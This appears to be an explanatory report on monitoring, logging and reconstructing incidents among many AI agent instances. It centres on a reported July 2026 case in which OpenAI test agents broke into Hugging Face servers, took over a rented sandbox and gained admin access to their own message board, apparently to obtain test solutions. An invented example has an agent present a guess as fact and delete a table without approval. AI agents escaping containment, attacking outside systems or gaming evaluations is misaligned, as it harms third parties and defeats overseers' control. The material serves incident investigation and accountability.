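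There is less evidence about monitors in daily use. Anthropic's risk report includes the company's own evaluations of how it automatically monitors its internal use of Claude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part of the report that contains these evaluations, but the review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it wasn't an independent test of how often the monitors err. In the July inquiry, Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

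Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Staff would have to check about 112 alerts for each harmful run they found, and one harmful run would escape completely. At ten minutes per alert, the checking would take about 168 hours. The table shows how different improvements would change this:

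| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every harmful run | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Alerts only if a second, equally accurate monitor agrees | 8 | 10 | 45% |

The last row assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If both use the same model, they may well be wrong about the same runs, in which case the second adds little. Anderson recommends that a monitor use a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, because instances of one model can fail in the same way at the same time. That is also a reason to use a different model for each monitor.

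Because false alarms are so common, the automatic response to a single alert should be easy to undo. Pausing 1,000 harmless runs for a few minutes is a nuisance, but ending them could destroy days of work.

The calculation also treats every run separately, although harmful runs may be connected. If the nine true alerts all involved instances that had written to the same folder, and the false alerts had nothing in common, grouping alerts by shared resource would put those nine in one group. Staff could then investigate them first, as one case.

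## Reconstructing an incident from the records of many instances

Monitoring will sometimes miss an incident or catch it only after the damage is done. Investigators then have to work out what happened from the remaining records. No single transcript covers the whole incident, and the decisive step may be in the transcript of an instance that nobody suspects.

### The procedure

An investigation has seven steps, and each depends on the ones before it:

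1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, transcripts, saved contexts and shared files before anyone cleans up, and turn off automatic deletion.
2. List the instances that ran during the period or touched the affected systems, including those that have ended.
3. Test completeness. Take a random sample of known effects, such as messages or database changes, and count how many lead back to a recorded action.
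4. Join the logs, matching each action in the harness's records with its effect in the receiving system's.
5. Order the events by counters, versions and messages, using clock times only where these give no answer.
6. Trace causes backwards from the harm, through what each instance had read and who had given it work.
7. State how confident each finding is and what evidence could overturn it.

Investigators who skip the third step may blame the last instance on file, because the transcript they need to trace the incident further back is missing.

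### How the July inquiry found its instances

The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues is the most detailed public example. Two authors from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

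OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the last events the inquiry covered. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. A continuous copy of the board, stored where no agent could reach it, would have removed the doubt.

The investigators had no list of participating instances. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This kind of search is more likely to find instances that did something already known to be suspicious. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. Some of these 1,196 transcripts were already in the first set.

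The fuller set showed that "PHASEONE" on the board was an agent's name, usually referring to the successor that had taken over PHASEONE10841's notes. The investigators had thought it meant a phase of some joint project. With a register of instances and a log of which ones had opened the board's folder, one query would have replaced both searches.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

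On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the instances that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. Because this sample was so small, OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those. With an allowance for matches the search missed, the first 285 or so transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

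This result changed the inquiry. The investigators had proposed using a broader set of data on 3 August, but OpenAI had kept using the existing transcripts because collecting more would take a lot of time. After its own test, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them the broader set.

The investigators then used AI agents to trace another 100 messages. They found the exact tool call for 93, the likely instance but not the action for six, and neither for one. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact tool call could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

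Some of the gaps are due to resets, and others to transcripts that stopped early. Three of the sampled messages appeared 30 minutes to three and a half hours after the transcripts of their apparent writers ended.

If the board had stored an instance identifier and a call number with every entry, nobody would have had to search for the writers. Reset and end events would have shown which transcripts had gaps and how long the gaps were.

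The investigators also had to reassemble the board. OpenAI's copy contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the agents' usual prefix for messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators ended up with more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. Logging each upload as a single action would have avoided this work.

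### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing power, so the investigators estimated them.

They looked for places where an instance had received the current time, for example by running the `date` command or loading a web page with a fresh timestamp. They then assumed that the actions between these readings were evenly spaced. If a transcript shows 10:00 at entry 40 and 10:10 at entry 60, this method places entry 50 at 10:05. But if entry 41 was a command that ran for nine minutes, entry 50 actually came at about 10:09:30.

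The investigators measured the error by hiding one known reading at a time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 readings, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because clock readings tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had a close neighbour. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls. Ten fell between clock readings, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes of the exact times.

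That is accurate enough for a history of the attack, but not for deciding which of two instances acted first. The board received a new message or file about every six seconds on average, so an error of 12 seconds can easily reverse the order of two of them. A large error can also produce an impossible sequence of events. One scan found an instance that seemed to have altered a tool-call record before the board existed. The investigators suspect that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or no tampering had occurred.

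If the harness had put a time and a counter on every action, the investigators would not have needed any of these estimates.

### Tracing the attack back to a request

To connect the instances, the investigators had a model pick out the most important messages each instance had written or read, then matched the writes with the reads. This produced a database of about 110,000 messages with some of their context. This count is too high, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

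With these links, they could trace the attack on Hugging Face back through several instances. The table compares their approximate times with those in OpenAI's technical report.

| Agent | Step | Inquiry (UTC) | OpenAI (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | Finds a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks the board for credentials | 9 July, 08:00 | Not listed |
| 38148c | Finds working credentials and posts them | 10 July, 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
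| 38148c | Uploads a dataset that makes a Hugging Face server reveal its own files | 11 July, 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| JAN183411 | Runs commands on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

An investigator who looked only at JAN183411 would have found the instance that broke in, but not the request that probably started the search for credentials 56 hours earlier. Like B's note, that request influenced other instances through a shared space. Records of each read and write, including the version involved, would have shown these links without a model having to judge which messages mattered.

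The times in the two reports agree closely, but the reports are not fully independent. OpenAI's report drew partly on the inquiry, and the investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details.

Two records can also agree on a time and still lead to different accounts. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put it at about 23:00 and found that the writer had discovered how to create folders seven hours earlier. OpenAI may therefore have counted an early test folder as a message.

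### The limits of the inquiry

The AI analysts were the largest source of uncertainty that the investigators could not remove. They produced well over a thousand pages, too much for three people to check. One AI analyst initially missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts but had little time to read the analysis from three of them.

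GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reading the transcripts, also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have. Using a different company's model for at least some of the reading would have reduced this risk.

OpenAI also set the terms of access, including the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could request data but couldn't query OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. According to the report's opening statement, OpenAI removed nothing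 else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

The investigation is open to criticism because the company under investigation chose the period, supplied the evidence and could edit the result. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the API credits, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. But they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions during drafting and editing.

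The terms weaken some findings more than others. The investigators checked for themselves whether the transcripts from 7 to 13 July were complete, and found that the first set was inadequate. For 26 June to 6 July, they saw only one transcript and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

### The same attack seen from Hugging Face

Hugging Face had no transcripts, so it had to work backward from the effects of the attack. Its most useful evidence came from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that belonged to neither company and that a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal. The agents had taken over the sandbox, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while shutting the agents out.

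Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline. Hugging Face matched the recovered logs with its own platform's records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in roughly 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The attacking agents had encrypted many of their programs and split them into pieces, and Hugging Face used openly available AI models to decipher most of them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse the full log of actions.

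Not all of the 17,600 actions took place inside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily figures, including 3,779 actions on 9 July and a peak of 7,677 on 11 July. On 9 July the agents had not yet found the credentials they used in the attack, so many of that day's actions must have taken place elsewhere, such as in the rented sandbox.

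Hugging Face's summary describes the attacker as "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 participating instances. The two accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test solutions, but it had no access to the instances' reasoning, which could distinguish this motive from others. An AI analysis of 100 instances that joined during the busiest hour found that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These categories overlap, and the investigators did not check them closely.

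Hugging Face's conclusions about the damage also depend on what it recovered. It reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing left the system. An incident report should therefore name the logs used to support each negative finding.

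The matching credentials and server address described earlier linked the two investigations on 20 July. The credentials alone suggested a connection but did not prove it, since two attackers can steal the same password. The server address, together with an outside storage account that appeared in both investigations, made a coincidence very unlikely. A searchable log of every outside address that OpenAI's agents had contacted might have revealed the connection three days earlier, when OpenAI first wrote to Hugging Face.

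### Finding the responsible step automatically

Researchers are trying to automate the search for the step that caused a failure. This work started with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark called Who&When. According to *FALAT* (2026), the benchmark has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people have labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error in each run.

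Failure attribution usually means finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes *step accuracy*, the share of runs in which a method finds that exact step, from *agent accuracy*, the share in which it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the log to narrow the search. Their best scores were 53.5% for agent accuracy and 14.2% for step accuracy.

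Later methods focus more on how steps depend on one another. *FALAT* and *DeFA* (2026) use these dependencies to guide the search, while *BLADE* (2026) examines how agents used the information available to them. If an audit trail recorded reads, many of the dependencies could be taken directly from it, and fewer would have to be inferred from the text.

The test data have also improved. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Each began as a successful run into which an error was inserted, and was kept only if it then failed. This gives much better evidence of the cause than a person's judgement after the fact, though inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

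Some scores count near misses as correct. *DeFA* reports exact matches but also counts predictions within one or three steps of the right answer, and *FALAT* allows up to five. In the invented incident, the deletion came three steps after B's note. If the correct answer is the note, a method that selected the deletion would pass the three-step test despite identifying the wrong instance.

There may not be a single correct answer either. One expert might blame B for writing the note, while another might blame C1 for trusting it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces an expert-labelled benchmark that allows several perspectives on the same failure.

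All these methods need a log. Nian and colleagues report that, in controlled experiments, they could partly recover information about responsibility when the ordinary logs were missing. They add that investigators can combine surviving evidence from several systems but can't recreate evidence that no system captured. In the July inquiry, similarly, messages on the board showed that an instance had been active during an erased period, but investigators couldn't use them to recover the reasoning it had lost.

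For now, automatic attribution is best used to suggest where an investigator should look first. Each benchmark case is a single ordered log of a run that gave a wrong answer. In an incident with hundreds of instances, someone has to join and order the logs before applying these methods.

### Solving the invented incident

With the records proposed in earlier sections, Maria's company can trace the deletion of `orders_archive` in five queries:

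```
-- 1. Which instance deleted the table?
SELECT instance, restart, run, user, time
FROM   database_log
WHERE  action = 'delete_table' AND resource = 'orders_archive';

-- 2. What had it read, and did anyone approve the deletion?
SELECT call, read, approval
FROM   intents
WHERE  instance = 'C1' AND restart = 0 AND action = 'delete_table';

-- 3. Which instance wrote that version of the note?
SELECT instance, restart, time
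FROM   file_log
WHERE  action = 'write' AND resource = 'shared_note' AND version = 1;

-- 4. What has happened to that instance since it started?
SELECT time, event, details
FROM   lifecycle
WHERE  instance = 'B';

-- 5. What had it done before the reset?
SELECT call, time, action
FROM   intents
WHERE  instance = 'B' AND restart = 0
ORDER BY call;
```

| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | `C1`, restart 0, run `R7`, for `maria`, at 14:06 |
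| 2 | Call 2; had read version 1 of `shared_note`; approval: none |
| 3 | `B`, restart 0, at 14:02 |
| 4 | Started at 14:00; reset at 14:03 to its 14:01 state; restart number 0 → 1 |
| 5 | One call, which wrote the note at 14:02 |

The fourth answer saves the investigator from relying on B's denial, because it points to the preserved transcript from before the reset.

The fifth answer shows that B wrote the note as its first action, without searching the code or querying the database. In the preserved transcript, B's stated reasoning is that a table with "archive" in its name was probably an old copy. The note presented this guess as a fact, and C1 had no way to tell that it was a guess.

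The start event for C1 contains C's prompt to remove tables that were no longer in use. Neither this prompt nor Maria's original request mentioned `orders_archive`. The database's sequence numbers show that A had read the table just before the deletion, so the note was wrong.

The investigator can be very confident that C1 deleted the table, that it had read version 1 of the note and that B wrote that version before its reset. The investigator can only infer that the note led to the deletion, but the inference is strong because C1's only other call was to read the note. Running copies of C1 with and without the note, as described earlier, would test this inference.

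Before writing the report, the investigator should correct the note and urgently search `file_log` for every other instance that has read version 1.

### Turning the incident into a drill

A team can test whether its records are good enough to reconstruct an incident by staging one on a test copy of its systems. Someone outside the response team writes a script in which one instance leaves a false note, a reset erases that instance's memory, and another instance acts on the note. That person also sets one machine's clock 90 seconds fast and removes part of one transcript. The responders learn only that a table is missing.

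| Time limit | What the responders must produce |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | The instance that deleted the table, and a list of its running descendants |
| 20 minutes | What that instance had read, and which other instances had read the same thing |
| 30 minutes | Where the false information came from, how confident they are, and which records are missing |

The final limit matches OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert. The earlier limits are only a suggested starting point, and a team whose instances can do damage faster should shorten them.

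Responders should lose more points for naming the wrong instance than for answering "the records don't show this", because a wrong answer can end the search. When they get stuck, the team should write down the missing field or log and add it before the next drill. The team should also repeat the drill with 1,000 instances, and without help from the engineer who built the logging, since either change can expose a method that worked only because the case was small or familiar.

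Between drills, the team can use the inquiry's sampling test by picking 100 random database changes each month and trying to trace each one to an instance and a tool call. Even if it traces all 100, as many as 3% of all changes could still be untraceable, so it is worth continuing to sample.

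## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

The five queries showed that C1 deleted `orders_archive` after reading B's note. If a customer now demands compensation for lost order records, knowing which instance acted isn't enough for Maria's company to decide whether it owes the money, or whether Maria or the agent's developer should bear some of the blame.

### Who acted, what caused it and who must answer

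An investigation should separate three findings. *Attribution* identifies the instance that performed the action. *Causation* identifies what led to the action, which may include people, settings and other instances. *Responsibility* identifies the person or organisation that must explain the harm, pay for it or prevent a repeat. Good records can settle attribution and provide much of the evidence about causation, but responsibility also depends on laws, contracts and job descriptions.

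| | Did it delete the table? | How did it contribute? | Must it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Trusted the note without checking the database | No |
| B | No | Presented a guess as a fact | No |
| Maria | No | Made a request that didn't mention the table | To her employer, for her own decisions |
| The operator (Maria's company) | No | Let instances delete tables without a person's approval | Yes, to the customer |
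| The agent's developer | No | Perhaps supplied a model that often presents guesses as facts | Perhaps, under a contract or product law |

Neither instance can usefully be held responsible. An instance has no assets to compensate the customer with, and shutting down C1 wouldn't make its successors any less likely to make the same mistake. Maria's name is on every record of the run, but that doesn't show that she chose the deletion.

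The July attack shows how the findings can implicate different organisations. OpenAI's agents were able to take over the rented Modal sandbox because, according to the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the customer had published an address that let anyone on the internet run code there. Modal's technology chief said that the platform's own isolation had held. A perfect log of instances would have established that the agents took over the sandbox, but not how to divide the responsibility.

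### What one instance's fault shows about the others

A, B, C and C1 all run model `m4` with configuration `f83a`, so any of them might have made the same mistake with C1's context, and replacing C1 with a fresh instance fixes nothing. C1's mistake is therefore much stronger evidence about how the other three would act than an employee's deletion of the wrong table would be about colleagues.

One deletion doesn't show how common the fault is, though. The investigator is examining C1 precisely because something went wrong. If each of 1,000 instances had only a 0.1% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is

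1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The company can measure the rate by restoring C1's context many times in isolation, as described earlier. Changing one thing at a time also helps locate the fault:

| Result | Where the remedy probably lies |
|---|---|
| Other models rarely delete the table with the same settings | The model |
| The same model rarely deletes it with different instructions | The configuration |
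| Copies delete it only after reading the note | The way instances write and check shared notes |
| Every version deletes it now and then | The permissions |

The company can change the permissions before it has these results, because requiring a person to approve each deletion reduces the risk in all four cases. Only the developer can correct the model or find out whether other customers' instances fail in the same way, so the company should send the developer the model version, the configuration and the relevant context.

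After the July attack, OpenAI acted on the model as well as on individual runs. Lowenstein Sandler reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable pre-release model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

Evidence from one instance applies best to others in a similar position. An instance with the same model and settings as C1 may be at little risk of making C1's mistake if it never reads shared notes. A company that pauses every instance of `m4` may therefore stop a lot of harmless work, but that is usually acceptable until it has found the cause.

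### Harm that no single instance completes

B and C1 each performed a distinct step, but in other cases many instances take the same action, which is harmless from one instance and damaging in total. Suppose 100 instances each send 50 requests a minute to a supplier's service, which fails above 4,000 a minute. Each instance stays within its own limit of 60, but together they send 5,000 and the service goes down.

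Lawyers often ask whether harm would have happened *but for* a particular act. If any one of these instances had not run, the other 99 would still have sent 4,950 requests, enough to cause the outage, so by this test no instance caused it. Under a more suitable test, an instance contributed if it was a necessary member of some group large enough to cause the harm. Any 81 of the instances send 4,050 requests, which is enough, but removing one leaves too few at 4,000. Every instance belongs to such a group, so all 100 contributed equally.

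The operator limited each instance's requests but not the total, and a shared limit would prevent a repeat. Dividing the blame among the hundred instances would help nobody, but instance records are still needed to reach this conclusion. With one shared account, the supplier's log would look the same if a single instance had got stuck in a loop and sent nearly all the requests. In that case, a shared limit would reduce the requests without fixing the loop.

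Joint harm also changes what an investigator needs to recover. The delegation chain in C1's token shows how authority passed from Maria to C1. A network of contributions shows everything that the deletion depended on:

```
Chain
  Maria -> C -> C1 -> deletion

Network
  Maria's request -> C's prompt -> C1 --------+
  B's guess -> shared note -> C1's reading ---+--> deletion
  rule allowing deletion without approval ----+
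```

The chain is better for finding who authorised the work, and it is short enough to check quickly. An auditor trying to find what needs fixing is better off using the network, because only the network includes B and the permission rule. Nian and colleagues require that an auditor be able to recover whichever of the two is relevant to each violation. They point out that work on authenticated delegation covers who has permission to act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved.

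A network can also grow too large to be useful. If every action relied on five earlier ones, going back three steps would add 155 actions (5 + 25 + 125). Investigators should keep the connections that could have changed the outcome and label the uncertain ones as possible contributions. They should also include decisions that left no tool call, such as the company's choice of permission rule, or the network will show only what the instances did.

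### Why the operator should answer whichever instance acted

There is a strong case for making the operator compensate an injured outsider without first determining which instance acted. The operator chose to use the agent, set its permissions, benefits from its work and can stop it. Courts already hold employers responsible for much of the harm that employees cause at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong.

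Operator responsibility also gives the company a reason to keep good records. Customers cannot see the company's logs, so if they had to identify the instance to win a claim, a company could protect itself by keeping poor records. Under operator responsibility, poor records only make it harder for the company to defend itself or to recover the money from someone else.

The main objection is that an operator may pay for a defect it could not have found. If B's tendency to state guesses as facts came from the model's training, the developer was better placed to discover and correct it. This is a good reason to let the operator recover some of the cost from the developer, but the customer should not have to wait for compensation while the two companies argue.

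Instance records are valuable in that argument because they can show whether the operator ignored warnings, whether another company's instance supplied the false information, and whether the same model version failed under other settings. They can also show that Maria was not at fault. If C requested permission to delete tables and nobody told her, disciplining her would be unfair and would not fix the cause.

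California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. As reported, the allegation concerns the company's conduct and doesn't depend on which of the roughly 700 participating instances took each step. Instance records could still help show whether the attack was foreseeable, because they can document what agents had done beforehand and what staff could have known about those actions.

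### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs, but they cover only *high-risk* systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Maria's coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants for her company probably would.

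The Act distinguishes a *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from a *deployer*, which uses it. Maria's company would be a deployer if it had bought the agent, and both a provider and a deployer if it had built the agent itself.

| Law | Who must act | Duty | Applies from | Must records name an instance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly |
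| AI Act, Article 19 | The same providers | Keep logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep logs under their control for at least six months; report serious incidents immediately | The same dates | Not expressly |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | No |
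| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | No |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain safety laws. A system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

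The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. But it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious enough risk.

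A company could therefore log 1,000 instances under one name without breaking an express rule. The log might still fall short of Article 12, which requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. If one of 1,000 instances of a hiring agent applied an outdated rule, a merged log might not show which applicants were affected. An authority could reasonably call that inadequate, but the company can't be sure in advance. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

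*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a strict reading of Article 12, under which the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI. The paper reasons that many serious failures come from unclear roles, faulty delegation or weak oversight. This supports recording approvals and handovers, but it is a legal argument rather than a ruling.

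Companies should also check compliance guides against the law itself. Sharif's draft logging format includes a table that matches its features to the Act, but the draft gives the old starting date of August 2026 and attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26.

Technical standards may eventually settle some of these details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, is still in preparation. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. Once the EU cites a European standard such as this in its official journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the Act's corresponding requirements.

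An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), describes a log entry's source identifier as a label for the component, system, user or outside observer that produced it. Both an instance identifier and `agent_svc` would fit this description. The draft requires systems to be able to link related events where this is technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. It also says log entries should follow the order of events where feasible, which is easier within one instance than across 1,000.

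The two state laws concern the companies that develop the most powerful models, so they would not apply to Maria's company. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines in the table and reports that New York's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A report under California's law must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident and a short description. None of this requires an instance identifier, and a deleted table would not normally count as such an incident.

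Short reporting deadlines are still a reason to keep good instance records. Lowenstein Sandler counts about ten days between the agent's reported escape from its test environment and OpenAI's recognition that the activity came from its own tests. A company that took that long could not send a useful report within 72 hours of the event. The law firm recommends drills in which responders don't know at first that the attack began inside their own systems. It also expects regulators, insurers and opposing lawyers to ask which system acted, under whose authority, and whether the company can reconstruct the sequence. Companies may start keeping instance records to answer those questions before any statute requires them to.

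### What six months of records would take

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances around the clock. Each makes 200 tool calls an hour, and a full record of each call, with its arguments, results and related text, takes 20 kilobytes:

- Per hour: 1,000 × 200 × 20 KB = 4 GB
- Per day: 4 GB × 24 = 96 GB
- Over 183 days, or about six months: 96 GB × 183 ≈ 17.6 TB

A second copy would double this, and so would keeping high-risk records for 12 months, as Sharif recommends to leave time for audits and investigations. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, one 17.6-terabyte copy would cost about $350 a month. For most companies that could afford to run 1,000 instances, storage costs are a weak reason to delete evidence. Privacy and security are better reasons, since a full archive would contain six months of customer data, internal documents and anything else the instances had read.

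A company can reduce that exposure by separating each record's core fields, such as identifiers, times, actions, permissions, approvals and outcomes, from its content. For example, the core fields might take 1 kilobyte and the content the other 19, and 2% of calls might have serious effects or supply information to a call that does.

| Material | Time kept | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Core fields for every call | 183 days | 0.88 TB |
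| Content of every call | First 30 days | 2.74 TB |
| Content of the selected 2% | Remaining 153 days | 0.28 TB |
| Total | | 3.9 TB |

This removes about 78% of the archive. The company should sort the material roughly as follows:

| Treatment | Material |
|---|---|
| Keep in full | Core fields; deletions, payments, outside messages and permission changes; the prompts and notes behind them |
| Keep a fingerprint after 30 days | Routine reads, search results, and large files that another system already stores |
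| Delete or never record | Passwords, keys and tokens; personal data that no likely investigation needs |

It is essential to keep the material behind each serious action. B's note was a routine write to a shared file, so a rule based only on the type of action would have deleted its content after 30 days. The `read` field in C1's record lets software find the note and keep it. As soon as the company learns of an incident or expects a lawsuit, it should suspend all deletion for the runs involved.

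For a high-risk system, deleting the content after 30 days could breach the six-month minimum if the content forms part of the logs that Article 12 requires, and a fingerprint would probably not be an adequate substitute. Because the Act doesn't list the required data for most systems, the operator should decide before deployment which fields belong to the legal log and write down its reasons. Keeping the full 17.6 terabytes under strict access controls may be the safer choice.

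### Privacy and the value of evidence

An auditor can use a fingerprint to confirm a surviving copy, but not to restore deleted text. Even one extra space in the copy would prevent a match. If the company replaced B's note with a fingerprint and nobody had a copy, the auditor would learn only that B had written something.

Companies may not expect that someone can also recover a birth date from its fingerprint by guessing. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a computer could try them all in well under a second and find the one that matches. Mixing a random value into each fingerprint prevents this as long as the value stays secret. If the company erases the random value along with the content, nobody can recover the birth date by guessing or use the fingerprint to confirm a match.

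Personal data enters transcripts easily. An instance that looks up a customer's order may also receive the customer's name, address and past complaints. The harness should remove unneeded personal data before storing a record, and the company should separately store the table that links staff pseudonyms to real names.

Suppose that in the second month, the customer asks the company to erase their data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. If no exception applies, the company can erase the content and keep the core record showing that an instance looked up an order. Sharif sets a 30-day limit for such requests and wants companies to check fingerprints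 for personal data too.

The AI Act requires logs of remote biometric identification to identify the people who verified each result. A company that automatically replaced every name with an untraceable pseudonym would fail that requirement. Sharif's claim that the Act's record-keeping rules don't require companies to retain personal data is therefore too broad.

A company may rely on evidence that another company can delete. If a model provider deletes its copies of exchanges after 30 days, an inquiry that opens later than that can't use them to check the company's own log. Articles 19 and 26 don't by themselves solve this problem, because they cover only logs under a company's control. The company should copy what it needs before the provider deletes it, or negotiate a longer retention period. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a written agreement between the system's provider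 and its suppliers about the information and technical access needed for compliance. That agreement is a sensible place to set out who keeps which logs and for how long.

### Giving outside investigators access

Some investigators can demand records. The EU's AI Office can request information and carry out inspections for the systems it supervises. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it does. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through market surveillance authorities.

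Other investigators depend on an agreement with the company, as METR did at OpenAI. A company can avoid negotiating the terms during a crisis by adopting a standing policy. The policy could give investigators direct, read-only access to the core fields for every instance, so they could draw their own samples. They would then request content for particular calls, and an independent person would decide any dispute about privacy or trade secrets. The company should log what the investigators open, because their access also exposes personal data.
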